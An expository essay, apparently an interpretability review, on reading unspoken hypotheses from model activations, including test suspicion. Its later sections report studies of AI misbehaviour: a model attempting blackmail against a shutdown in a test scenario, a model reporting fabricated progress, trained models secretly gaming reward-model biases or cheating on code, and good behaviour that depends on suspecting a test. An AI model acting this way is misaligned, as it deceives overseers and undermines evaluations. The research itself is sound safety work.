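Arithmetic gives cleaner examples because intermediate results need not appear in the text. Gurnee and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it answered 49. At the last token of the prompt, 21 reached the top of the J-lens list about 71% of the way through the layers. The next intermediate result, 42, reached the top about eight percentage points later, and 49 ranked first only in the final layers.

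To check these depths without the J-lens, the researchers took the mean activation over prompts in which the first sum had some other value, subtracted the mean over prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference to the activation at a single layer. This changed the answer at layers around the 71% mark but not at much earlier or later ones. The same procedure applied to 42 changed the answer around the 79% mark.

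Swaps on Sonnet 4.5 show that the model uses these numbers in later steps of its calculation. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63, the model's top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, the top answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The effect of the vector for 63 therefore depended on where it entered the calculation. If it had merely pushed the model towards saying a certain number, both swaps should have led to the same answer.

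But the J-lens did not reveal every step. Swapping the vectors for 4 and 17 had almost no effect, and 21 appeared already computed. The researchers infer that the first addition happens outside the J-space. The J-lens can therefore show a model's unspoken conclusion without showing all the steps that led to it.

In two other experiments, the concept appears in neither the prompt nor the correct answer. In one, the model was told to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. Midway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". Neither number was related to the sentence being copied, though the instruction required the model to compute both.

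In the other, a sentence described a trip with croissants and the Louvre, without mentioning France, and the model had to name a country that the sentence did not describe. To do this reliably, it has to recognise France. The researchers selected 63 such items on which the model did well. Ablating the implied concept's J-lens vector in the earlier readable layers made the model name the forbidden concept about five times as often. The same ablation hardly affected its ability to name the concept when asked, and suppressing a different concept from the same category had a clearly smaller effect on avoidance. Here the model uses its representation of a concept to keep that concept out of its answer.

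### Possibilities the task does not require

All of these concepts help the model do what the prompt asks. A refrigerant leak is different, because a model can give a fluent and reasonable list of faults without considering one. A model that always represents "spider" when counting a spider's legs may still not represent a leak when dust on the coils is a good enough answer. The spider is also the only animal that fits its description, whereas several faults can explain a warm refrigerator. The two-hop results therefore show that models can represent concepts that they do not mention, but not how often they consider alternatives that they do not need for the answer.

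Some readouts show assessments that nobody asked for. Gurnee and colleagues used a message from someone who had taken Tylenol and whose pain was gone. One version gave the dose as a standard 1,000 mg, and the other as a dangerous 8,000 mg. While the model was processing the words about the pain, before the user had asked for anything, the J-lens showed "safe" and "safely" for the lower dose and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the higher one. For the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, it showed words such as "pain" and "feels" for both doses.

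This resembles what we would want to find for the refrigerator, namely a conclusion that depends on a detail of the description and is active before anyone mentions it. However, the assistant's replies to such messages usually express the same concern, so the example shows a possibility that the model represents before mentioning it, not one that it leaves out of its reply.

An experiment on preferences comes closer to showing a model withhold something. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food prices. They then wrote the start of its reply, committing it to the option it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, the J-lens showed "BUT" much more strongly than when they supplied the preferred option or a factual error. In 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the imposed option, and it never went back to argue for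 its own. The readout indicates a conflict that the text does not express, but not what the conflict is about, so it doesn't show that the model was considering reasons for the option it preferred.

In another case, the readout contains words for the suspicion itself. During a test of Opus 4.5, an automated auditor returned invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. The model ignored these claims in its reply and reported made-up progress in interpretability. At positions within the search results, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". A prompt injection is text planted in a document or web page to manipulate a model, so these words suggest that the model took the results for an attack.

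Neither the search results nor the reply stated this. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the omission to the suspicion, but for this transcript they report only the readout, not an intervention that tests this explanation.

The two kinds of readout can also differ on what a model represents as likely. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages, and in one case it replied in Russian to someone who wrote about drinking vodka alone at night. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoder's descriptions presented the user as a Russian speaker even before the word "vodka". When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. The descriptions also led them to the probable cause, which was faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

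Gurnee and colleagues had an automated investigator examine the same case with the J-lens, and it found no words related to Russian before "vodka". It saw only the top 25 words at a single layer, so it may have missed them. But the autoencoder's output may also have described more than the activations contained. The model could have learned from the faulty data to answer certain kinds of English in Russian without representing anything about the user's first language. The champagne test shows that "vodka" was not necessary for the switch, which fits both explanations.

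### "This may be a test"

Researchers have studied one unspoken possibility, that the model is being tested, in more detail than any other. It matters because a model could pass every test and still cause harm in use if it behaves well only when it represents its situation as a test.

In one well-known scenario, the model works as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. When Gurnee and colleagues gave this scenario to Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and it showed "leverage" and the first half of "blackmail" as the model read about the affair. They then ablated the vectors for "fictional", "simulation", "mock" and other words for artificial situations, and ran each of six versions of the scenario 30 times.

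The model attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs without the ablation and in 13 (7%) with it. The share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%.

As the 71% figure shows, the model wrote down its suspicion in most runs, if only in its reasoning, so the experiment mainly shows that the J-lens vectors contribute to a suspicion that the model also verbalizes. The researchers also chose the words from readouts on the same six prompts, and they compared the ablated model with the intact one, not with a model with as many unrelated words ablated. Some of the blackmail might therefore have come from general damage to the model's reasoning. In most of the ablated runs the model still refused, often because it judged blackmail to be wrong, so its good behaviour did not depend on the suspicion alone.

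Sparse autoencoders provide further evidence of a link between the representation and what the model writes. These networks learn to describe activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. One of these directions is active on hoax science papers and on the blackmail scenario, and the J-lens translates it as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The model called the scenario a test in 28 of 50 runs, and in 10 of 50 when this direction was suppressed.

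When a model represents the possibility that it is being tested but never mentions it, there is no written statement to compare a readout with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check their measurements against the truth. Instead, they varied how realistic the input was and checked whether the autoencoder's descriptions changed. The descriptions mentioned a test more often for evaluations than for real use, and less often after the researchers rewrote an evaluation to look more realistic. They also report unspoken reasoning about grading in training transcripts from another model, Claude Mythos Preview.

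Gurnee and colleagues repeated these checks on Opus 4.6 with a simple score based on the J-lens:

score = mean log p("fictional", "simulation") − mean log p(100 unrelated words),

where p is the probability the J-lens gives a word and the unrelated words include "recipe" and "guitar". They averaged the score over the readable layers.

They first compared the J-lens with the autoencoder method at the start of every assistant turn in a set of automated tests, about 94,000 positions. The autoencoder method flagged 198 of them, or 0.2%, as cases in which the model represented the situation as a test but did not say so. The share of conversations with at least one flagged turn could be much higher, since 0.2% is a rate per turn. A randomly chosen flagged position had a higher J-lens score than a randomly chosen unflagged one about 85% of the time.

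The two methods agree fairly well, but not well enough to pick out individual cases. For example, a cutoff that caught 60% of the flagged positions and wrongly included 10% of the others would be compatible with the 85%, but it would select about 120 flagged positions and more than 9,000 unflagged ones. The agreement also does not establish that the autoencoder is right, since both methods use the same activations and could be wrong in the same way.

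The researchers then steered the model towards "this is a test", which raised the score on all six sets of evaluations they tried, and towards "this is an ordinary conversation", which lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look realistic lowered the average score on all eleven sets for which they had both versions, and the decrease was statistically significant on eight.

Finally, they compared sixteen evaluations with real conversations on Claude.ai and programming sessions in Claude Code, both from within Anthropic. Scores for real use centred near 1.0, and the four highest-scoring evaluations, which included the blackmail scenario, scored two to three points higher. With natural logarithms, "fictional" and "simulation" were roughly 7 to 20 times as probable, relative to the unrelated words, as they were in real use. Twelve of the evaluations scored higher than the programming sessions, and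 ten scored higher than the conversations.

So the score is not a reliable sign of a test, and six evaluations did not stand out from ordinary chat. In those six, the model may not have represented the possibility of a test, or the two words may not have captured it.

A more basic problem is that a model can represent a situation as fictional without representing it as a test. Gurnee and colleagues found that "fictional" and "disclaimer" often rank highly when a user has asked the model to play a character, which also happens in real use. They also note that a conversation about novels might activate "fictional". Many evaluations use invented situations, so they could score higher because the model represents them as fiction, even if it doesn't represent them as tests.

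The realistic rewrites help because they keep the task and remove only the signs that it is artificial. But a model that represents "this company does not exist" would also respond to those signs, even if it did not represent "someone is checking what I do". Unlike the two words, the autoencoder's descriptions can express the difference between these representations.

Deliberately misaligned models partly make up for the lack of ground truth, because researchers know what they trained the models to do. One such model had learned to cater to supposed biases in the systems that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of its replies, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". The J-lens never showed these words in a comparison model without this training. The logit lens showed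 neither word in the misaligned model.

This confirms that the J-lens can reveal a topic that a model has learned to conceal. But the words appeared regardless of the question, so they reflect a standing feature of the model rather than a suspicion about a particular conversation, which should depend on what that conversation contains.

Results from a second misaligned model need more cautious interpretation. This model was first trained on documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. On ordinary programming requests, the J-lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "trick", which Gurnee and colleagues interpret as deceptive intent. However, these words were already prominent after the training on documents, before the reinforcement learning, so they may partly reflect the content of those documents rather than intent.

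Of these possibilities, the suspicion of being in a test comes closest to a hypothesis in the sense of the first section. The signal weakens when the evidence for a test weakens, and removing the signal in the blackmail scenario changes what the model does. But the evidence that a model can suspect a test without mentioning it comes from the large comparison on Opus 4.6, while the effect on behaviour was found in the blackmail scenario on Sonnet 4.5, where the model usually stated its suspicion. Gurnee and colleagues don't report an intervention restricted to runs in which the model didn't mention it.

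### Is this covert deliberation?

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory that the J-lens study applies to language models, interpret these results more boldly in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. According to this theory, specialised processes in the brain share a small amount of information through a "global workspace", and being conscious of something means that it has entered this workspace. Dehaene and Naccache call the words from the invented search results "covert thoughts", and they take such examples as clear indicators that the model has access to "a covert deliberation space".

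The intermediate results in arithmetic partly support this, since the model holds numbers it doesn't write and calculates with them. But deliberation also involves weighing alternatives. The J-lens would show much the same words, including "fake" and "fraud", for a model that is weighing whether the results are genuine and for one that has classified them as fake without considering anything else.

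Dehaene and Naccache propose testing whether the J-space represents how confident the model is and where the boundary lies between what it knows and what it doesn't. A readout of confidence could provide the separate measure of probability that the refrigerator example requires. So far they have only a hint of such self-monitoring. When researchers told the model not to think of something, words such as "damn" and "fail" appeared in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues admit that the instruction itself, rather than the model detecting its failure, could have produced these words.

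The theory also predicts that information enters the workspace all at once or not at all. Dehaene and Naccache objected that the first draft of the study had not shown this, so Anthropic's team added an experiment in which they replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries. In early layers the activation reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the model it settled close to one country or the other. Even when the mixture was balanced on average, the activation for most individual sentences settled close to one country.

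If hypotheses behaved in the same way, a possibility that is outweighed early might disappear from the J-space instead of remaining there with a low weight. The model would then leave it unmentioned because it no longer represented it in that form. But completing a sentence about visiting one country requires a single choice, while explaining a faulty refrigerator does not, since dust and a leak can both be plausible explanations, or even both be true.

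Limited capacity could also keep some possibilities out of the J-space. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were present in the J-space at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the 25 or so active vectors are best understood as facets of a single "state of mind" rather than 25 separate thoughts. On this view, a model already representing dust and door seals may have little capacity left to represent a leak.

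Their commentary is not an independent test. They measured nothing themselves, discussed the results with one of the study's senior researchers over several rounds while the work was in progress, and acknowledge that Claude Opus 4.8 helped with their first draft. The results on suspected tests come from Anthropic's work on its own models, whose activations outsiders cannot record. But Anthropic has released the J-lens code and trained natural language autoencoders for several open models, so other researchers can look for the same suspicion in those models.

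## Is the probe only detecting words in the prompt?

Suppose a probe for refrigerant leaks scores a customer's description of a refrigerator at 0.95. The model may have inferred a leak, or the description may just contain the word "leak". The residual stream starts as the current token's vector, and later layers may not erase it, so a linear probe can easily detect which words a prompt contains. A lexical cue is a word in the input, or a word closely associated with it, that lets a probe succeed even if the model does not represent the possibility itself.

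### How lexical cues get into a probe

In the simplest case, the positive training examples contain the word for what the probe is meant to detect. If the descriptions of leaks contain "leak" and the others don't, the direction that best separates them may just be the direction for that token. The usual test on new examples does not reveal this, because examples written in the same way also contain the word.

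Even matched pairs of prompts differ in some words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a probe for test recognition from 16 pairs of prompts with the same style, length and topic. The prompts in each pair differ only in wording that suggests a test or ordinary use, such as an explicit reference to a benchmark. The matching rules out many unrelated features, but the probe could still be detecting only this wording. The paper also evaluates the probe on four other datasets, which partly guards against this problem.

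Deleting the word from the prompt leaves related words, such as "hiss" in a description of a leak or "webs" in the spider question. Because word directions overlap, "webs" alone could raise the score of a "spider" probe. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Kunz and Kuhlmann as evidence that high probe scores often come from such superficial context.

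A probe that averages over positions can also detect the word itself. Suppose a prompt has 40 tokens, and w·h is 80 at the token "leak" and 0 everywhere else. The average is 2, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.88, even though the score comes entirely from one token. Using only the last token does not help if attention has carried information about the word forward to it. Only the positions before the mention are unaffected by the word.

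Averaging can also hide a real signal. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) varied how many positions they averaged before a natural language autoencoder described the result. As the window widened, the descriptions revealed a secret word less often, but signs that the model had made something up became more frequent until the window extended beyond the invented passage. Results from a single window size can therefore favour either conclusion.

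The two groups of examples may also differ in format or topic. If all the leak descriptions are technicians' reports and the others are customers' emails, the probe may learn to recognise reports. Finally, the probe may learn the task from its labelled examples instead of reading the answer from the model. For example, if the list of options is fixed, the probe can work out one option by eliminating the others, as the next section discusses.

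### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this last problem. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they drew a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary and gave the word that tag wherever it occurred. "Dog" might always count as an adverb, for example. Since the tags follow no rule, a probe can get them right only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and define

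selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, because the network would have learned almost any labelling of the words. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy on the real tags.

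Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one seems to represent a property best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because it could identify the word more easily there.

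*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that even when labels are random, the activations may still contain the information the control task needs. It extracts parts of speech by prompting the model instead of training a separate classifier, and it still reached 74.48% accuracy on randomly assigned tags. Hewitt and Liang's measure would rank it as the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggest the opposite. High accuracy on a control task can therefore reflect how well the activations preserve word identity as well as how much the probe can memorise.

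A more serious limitation for hidden hypotheses is that a probe can look very selective even if it only detects a word. A leak probe that relies entirely on "hiss" needs only one direction, but it would do badly on a control task that gives every word a random label, because it would have to memorise thousands of labels.

A better control targets the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve the task when copied into another run. Activations from earlier positions help more often, so a probe could succeed by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes had a higher probability of ranking a random helpful activation above a random unhelpful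 one than this control did, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The equivalent for the leak probe is to test whether it separates leaks from other faults when every description contains "hiss".

### Baselines that use only the text

Another check is to train a bag-of-words classifier on the same labelled examples. This classifier has no access to the model and receives only the number of times each word occurs. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model inferred anything.

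*Structured but Silent* (2026) reports this comparison for probes that predict which capabilities a request requires. On ordinary requests, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B got all three parts of the label right 94.02% of the time, and the bag-of-words classifier 83.26%. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe scored 60.45% and the bag-of-words classifier 38.64%. Two other text classifiers, one using short word sequences and one using sentence embeddings (vectors from a separate text model), did no better than bag-of-words on the misleading requests. The probe's larger lead on these requests is good evidence that it uses more than these classifiers can extract from the text. But its accuracy also fell by about a third, so familiar wording had helped it as well.

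The researcher can also train an input-embedding baseline, which is the same kind of probe applied to the model's token vectors before the first layer, averaged over the prompt. These vectors contain information about the words and their usual associations, but the model has not yet combined them. If the probe at layer 20 does better than this baseline, the improvement must come from the layers in between.

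A strong text-only baseline is harder to interpret. Activations are computed from the prompt, so a capable reader may infer a leak from the same description. If another language model matches the probe, the text supports the inference, but the model under study may still have made it too. A match counts against the probe only when the baseline is too simple to make the inference itself.

### A fraud probe on four prompts

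The most direct check is to vary the word and the situation separately. For example, an email to an accountant could begin with either "The fraud awareness course is on Tuesday" or "The first aid course is on Tuesday". After either opening, the rest of the email can be suspicious or ordinary. In the suspicious version, every invoice from a new supplier is just under the amount that requires a second signature, and the supplier's address is the purchasing manager's home. In the ordinary version, the invoices vary with the size of the order, and the address is a warehouse near the port.

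The scores below are invented to show what a detector of the word and a detector of the hypothesis would give.

| Email | Word detector | Hypothesis detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud course, suspicious invoices | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| First aid course, suspicious invoices | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Fraud course, ordinary invoices | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| First aid course, ordinary invoices | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A researcher who tests only the first and last emails cannot tell the detectors apart. With all four, she can calculate the average effect of each change. Adding the word raises the word detector's score by 0.89 and the hypothesis detector's by 0.07. Making the invoices suspicious raises the word detector's score by 0.01 and the hypothesis detector's by 0.80.

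The email about a fraud course and ordinary invoices makes any reader aware of fraud in the sense of the first section, even if they don't suspect this supplier. A readout for mere awareness could therefore correctly give it a high score. Distinguishing such a readout from a word detector requires the email with suspicious invoices and no mention of fraud.

A high score on that email could still come from the words "invoice", "limit" and "home". Matched negatives keep these words but change what they mean together. For example, every invoice might be just under the limit because the contract fixes one price per delivery, and the address might be nowhere near the purchasing manager's home. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia et al., 2026) uses the same idea to test descriptions of activations. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent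 Alice a book" contain the same words, so a description gets no credit for saying only that someone lent a book.

Paraphrases test whether the probe depends on particular words, and translations test whether it depends on English. But a probe that works in another language may still be responding to particular words. As described above, English word directions can be active while Claude processes Chinese, so a course on "Betrug", the German word for fraud, might activate the probe just as the English word does.

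The researcher should also include prompts that contain the word "fraud" without an accusation. "There was no fraud" negates it, a crossword with the answer "fraud" quotes it, and "I felt like a fraud when I won the prize" uses it in another sense. A high score on the negation is ambiguous, because someone who rules out fraud is still aware of it. A high score on the crossword is harder to interpret as suspicion of a supplier.

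### Probes for tests and deception

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) ran a similar four-way comparison on probes for test recognition in Llama 3.1 8B. These probes are usually trained to distinguish benchmark questions from chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova trained one on groups matched for length, then tested it on chat requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark-style questions. The probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the rigid format rather than to formal language.

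The probe also classified none of the conversational test items as tests. A second probe, trained on all four combinations of format and purpose, classified every conversational test item as a test and misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten chat requests.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), the conversational test items are opening lines from MuTual, a collection of dialogues, and need not contain any sign of a test. A probe that identifies all of them has probably learned what distinguishes MuTual lines from real chat messages. Devbunova describes the result as recovering a genuine context signal but acknowledges that the items are only a proxy. The study covers a single small model.

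Probes for deception have similar problems. In *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) built stress tests for two such probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, using only honest examples. The probes still flagged some examples as deceptive, and Gupta, Nutter and colleagues argue from these false alarms that the apparent detection of deception often depends on surface features. High-stakes vocabulary, villainous characters and role-play can all set off such a probe. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already acknowledged that their probes may detect topics related to deception.

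von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered factual questions either as a normal assistant or as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The character's instructions gave away which answers were false, and several earlier probes had been trained on data with the same flaw. The researchers therefore also placed the true answers after the character's instructions. Many probes then failed to separate true answers from false ones.

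To find out what the probes were detecting, the researchers built three datasets in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the instructions ask for an answer in square brackets, but the correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and a wrong answer appears as "[11]". In another, the false answer is more likely as text, and in the third, it agrees with what a character privately believes. Every earlier probe failed on at least one of these datasets.

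Some of these features are not words, but they mislead a probe in the same way. The researchers also define a lie by what the default assistant believes, so a probe that tracks the character's beliefs fails by definition, although it may be detecting something real. Their probe passed all three tests, which they designed themselves.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) gives a more favourable result. Scores from probes built with different words, including "evasion", "forgery" and "white lie", correlated at 0.84 to 0.97 within one cluster, while control probes formed a separate cluster. The paper takes this as support for the deception directions. The correlations suggest that each probe detects more than its own word, but all of them could still be detecting a shared topic.

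### When the readout writes sentences

A verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's activations. Its description can repeat the input or draw on the verbalizer's own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier methods, LIT and Patchscopes, for both problems. They asked questions such as which currency a country uses, and compared the methods with a language model that received only the original text and the question. For Llama 3.1 8B, this text-only baseline answered 64% of questions correctly on average, compared with 64% for LIT and 38% for Patchscopes. For Ministral 8B, the baseline outperformed both methods.

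The researchers then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answering from the reconstructed text alone was about as accurate as LIT on most question types. So a verbalizer could recover the prompt and answer from that, without reporting anything the model had worked out.

To test whether the answers draw on the knowledge of the model under study or of the verbalizer, Li and colleagues trained models on invented people with invented tastes. When only the model under study had learned about these people, both methods scored zero. When only the verbalizer had, it still gave correct details from the other model's activations. With LIT, for instance, it named the right favourite food in 45% of cases. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing may explain LIT's 12% for country, but it can't easily explain the 45% for food.

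Natural language autoencoders have the same two problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word and make false claims about it at a substantial rate. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several positions were more often true. These findings are about claims that a reader can verify against the text, and they may not hold for claims about what the model suspects.

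Lek and colleagues examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text, and such claims took up more than half of each autoencoder's output. Yet another model could use the descriptions to pick the correct continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The 76% to 93% range overstates the problem for our purposes, because "the model suspects a leak" would count as unsupported whenever the text does not say so, even if it were true. But the range also includes inventions, such as several false names for a musician whose real name is in the text.

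The training does little to remove such errors. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that changing one claim in an accurate description to a false one increased the error in the reconstructed activation by 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for a description of a different activation. A description can therefore reconstruct its activation almost as well as an accurate one would and still be wrong on an important point, such as whether the model suspects a leak.

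Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final training phase that rewards verifiable statements. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Lek and colleagues point out that checking descriptions against the source text favours repeating the text over reporting what only the activations reveal.

There is also evidence that autoencoders do more than repeat the input. Bazzani and Mossing, who worked with Anthropic, asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The information must have come from the text, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 could infer it from the text directly. The verbalizer may also have drawn some of the conclusions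 itself, since it is a further trained copy of Qwen3-8B.

A cleaner control keeps the text fixed and changes the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied a verbalizer to three versions of the same model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. The verbalizer gave a different answer for each version even though the prompt was identical, so it could not have been just copying the prompt. But the extra training may have made the secret word far more prominent than a passing suspicion would be.

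The benefit may also be smaller for ordinary behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), an AI agent predicted whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Three tools for reading activations did not improve its predictions over those of an agent with only the transcript, although all three had helped in earlier tests on specially trained models.

### When the cue is the evidence

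One objection to all these controls is that the associated words may be what leads the model to infer the concept. Without "spins webs", nothing in the question about legs suggests a spider. Similarly, removing the hiss, the oily residue and the low pressure from a description removes every reason to suspect a leak. The probe's score would then drop whether the probe was detecting only words or perfectly detecting the hypothesis.

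The same applies to Devbunova's experiment. A model might reasonably take a request rewritten as a four-option question for a test, whereas the first line of a dialogue does not look like one. The probe that failed the comparison therefore gave roughly the scores we would expect if it detected reasonable suspicion of a test. The labels are based on each prompt's source rather than on what a reader could infer from it. The probe might still respond only to layout, but the 94.5% error rate does not establish that it does.

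Rearranging the cue words is usually better than removing them. For example, "The pressure is low in the refrigerator and normal in the air conditioner" suggests a leak in the refrigerator, but the same sentence with "low" and "normal" swapped does not. A bag-of-words classifier must give both sentences the same score, so a probe that separates many such pairs, including pairs with new appliances and new wording, uses information about how the words fit together.

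The researcher can also vary how strongly a cue suggests a possibility. A hiss makes a leak more likely when nothing else explains it, but much less so if the customer adds that the hiss comes from a radiator beside the refrigerator. A probe that detects only the word "hiss" would respond about equally in both cases, while one that tracks the model's estimate of how likely a leak is should respond mainly in the first. The probe could still produce this pattern by combining the cues itself, so the researcher should repeat the comparison with a simple classifier on the input embeddings.

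## Are the options a model does not choose represented?

A model that says a refrigerator is faulty because its condenser coils are dusty may also have represented a leak as a possible explanation until just before it answered. Nobody can list every possible explanation for a faulty refrigerator, so researchers have mostly studied unchosen options in artificial tasks, where they know all the options and can check which one the model picked.

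### The other correct path

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small language models to find paths through graphs. Each prompt lists the connections of a random graph as pairs of numbered nodes, and the model has to write a path from the start node to the goal. Every graph contains two correct paths and a decoy path, and the three share no intermediate nodes. Once the model has written one correct path, the other is an option it did not choose.

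The researchers asked whether the model's activations over the prompt carry more information about this other path than about the decoy. These activations cover every position and nearly every layer, which is far too many numbers to compare directly. A neural network therefore compresses them into a single code from a fixed list, and its training favours codes from which a second network can reconstruct the activations. A similar network assigns a code to each path. The researchers then count how often each pair of codes occurs together and compute the mutual information

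I(H; C) = Σ p(h, c) log [ p(h, c) / (p(h) p(c)) ],

where h is the code for the prompt's activations and c is the code for a path. The result is zero if the two codes are independent. If there were two equally common path codes, and h always revealed which one applied, it would be one bit. The measure of interest is the ratio

I(H; other correct path) / I(H; decoy path),

which is above one if the activations carry more information about the unused correct path. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues computed it only for graphs that the model solved. They compared standard training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, with training in which it learns to predict several tokens ahead.

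| Training | Nodes in path | Ratio | Share of graphs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 4 | 7.60 | 92% |
| Several tokens | 4 | 6.29 | 88% |
| Next token | 6 | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6 | 1.82 | 85% |

The ratio is above one in every case, but much closer to one for the longer paths. Neither training method is consistently better. For both path lengths, the model that solved more graphs also had the higher ratio, but these are only two comparisons, and the accuracies on short paths are too close to mean much.

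No part of this method learns to predict the path from the activations, so the method cannot have solved the graph itself, as a probe might. The prompt determines the decoy as fully as it determines the other correct path, so activations that encoded all the connections equally should not favour either. However, the ratio does not show how much information there is, since 7.60 could mean 0.76 bits against 0.1 or 0.0076 bits against 0.001. It is also an average over many graphs, so it cannot show whether the model represented the other path in any particular graph.

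The result also doesn't show that the model compared the two paths. In the four-node task, the activations over the prompt carried more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal. A model that starts by marking every node connected to the goal would represent part of both correct paths, even if it then followed one without comparing it with the other.

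### Forks in written reasoning

Models that reason in writing pass many points at which they could have gone another way. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, measured how much depends on single tokens. They had GPT-3.5 write out a solution, then went back to each token and tried every alternative to which the model had given a probability of at least 5%. From each alternative, they let the model finish the text 30 times. This gives a distribution of final answers for every position t:

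o_t = Σ_w p(w | text before t) × (distribution of final answers after w).

In one question, the model had to identify an actress by her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia". From then on, nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara, who was born on the same day of a different year. If the model had written "Robin" instead, the distribution of answers would have been completely different.

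The researchers found at least one abrupt change of this kind in 63% of responses to a puzzle about the last letters of names, in 27 to 43% of responses to mathematics and knowledge questions, and in none of the responses about coin flips. They tested only about 30 questions per task because analysing each response takes roughly a million tokens.

These experiments show which answers GPT-3.5 could still have given, but not which ones it represented. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that language models may decide what to say as they go, whereas people usually have some intention before they speak. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that if two runs have identical text up to some token, the model is in the same state in both. If the runs then diverge because sampling picks different tokens, the divergence cannot show that the model had made different hidden choices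 beforehand. But this shared state could still represent both answers as possibilities.

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, searched the activations of Llama 3.2 3B for options the model did not choose. They first tested whether they could steer the model towards an answer it was not going to give. For each answer, they computed a difference-of-means direction from 500 solutions that ended in that answer and 500 that ended in a different one. They added this direction to the activations from a given token onwards, let the model finish the solution ten times, and measured how much more often it reached the answer than without steering.

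They ran this test on four questions the model was unsure about. In one, a book's price changes, and the model has to work out whether the seller makes a profit or a loss. The correct answer was a profit of 3%. The model calculated the cost correctly, but then wrote that it would calculate "the loss" and answered with a loss of 3%. Steering towards the correct answer often worked before the word "loss" and almost never afterwards. Across the tokens of this solution, the correlation between the success of steering and the answer's probability without steering was 0.57, with both on a logarithmic scale. The average over all four questions was 0.64.

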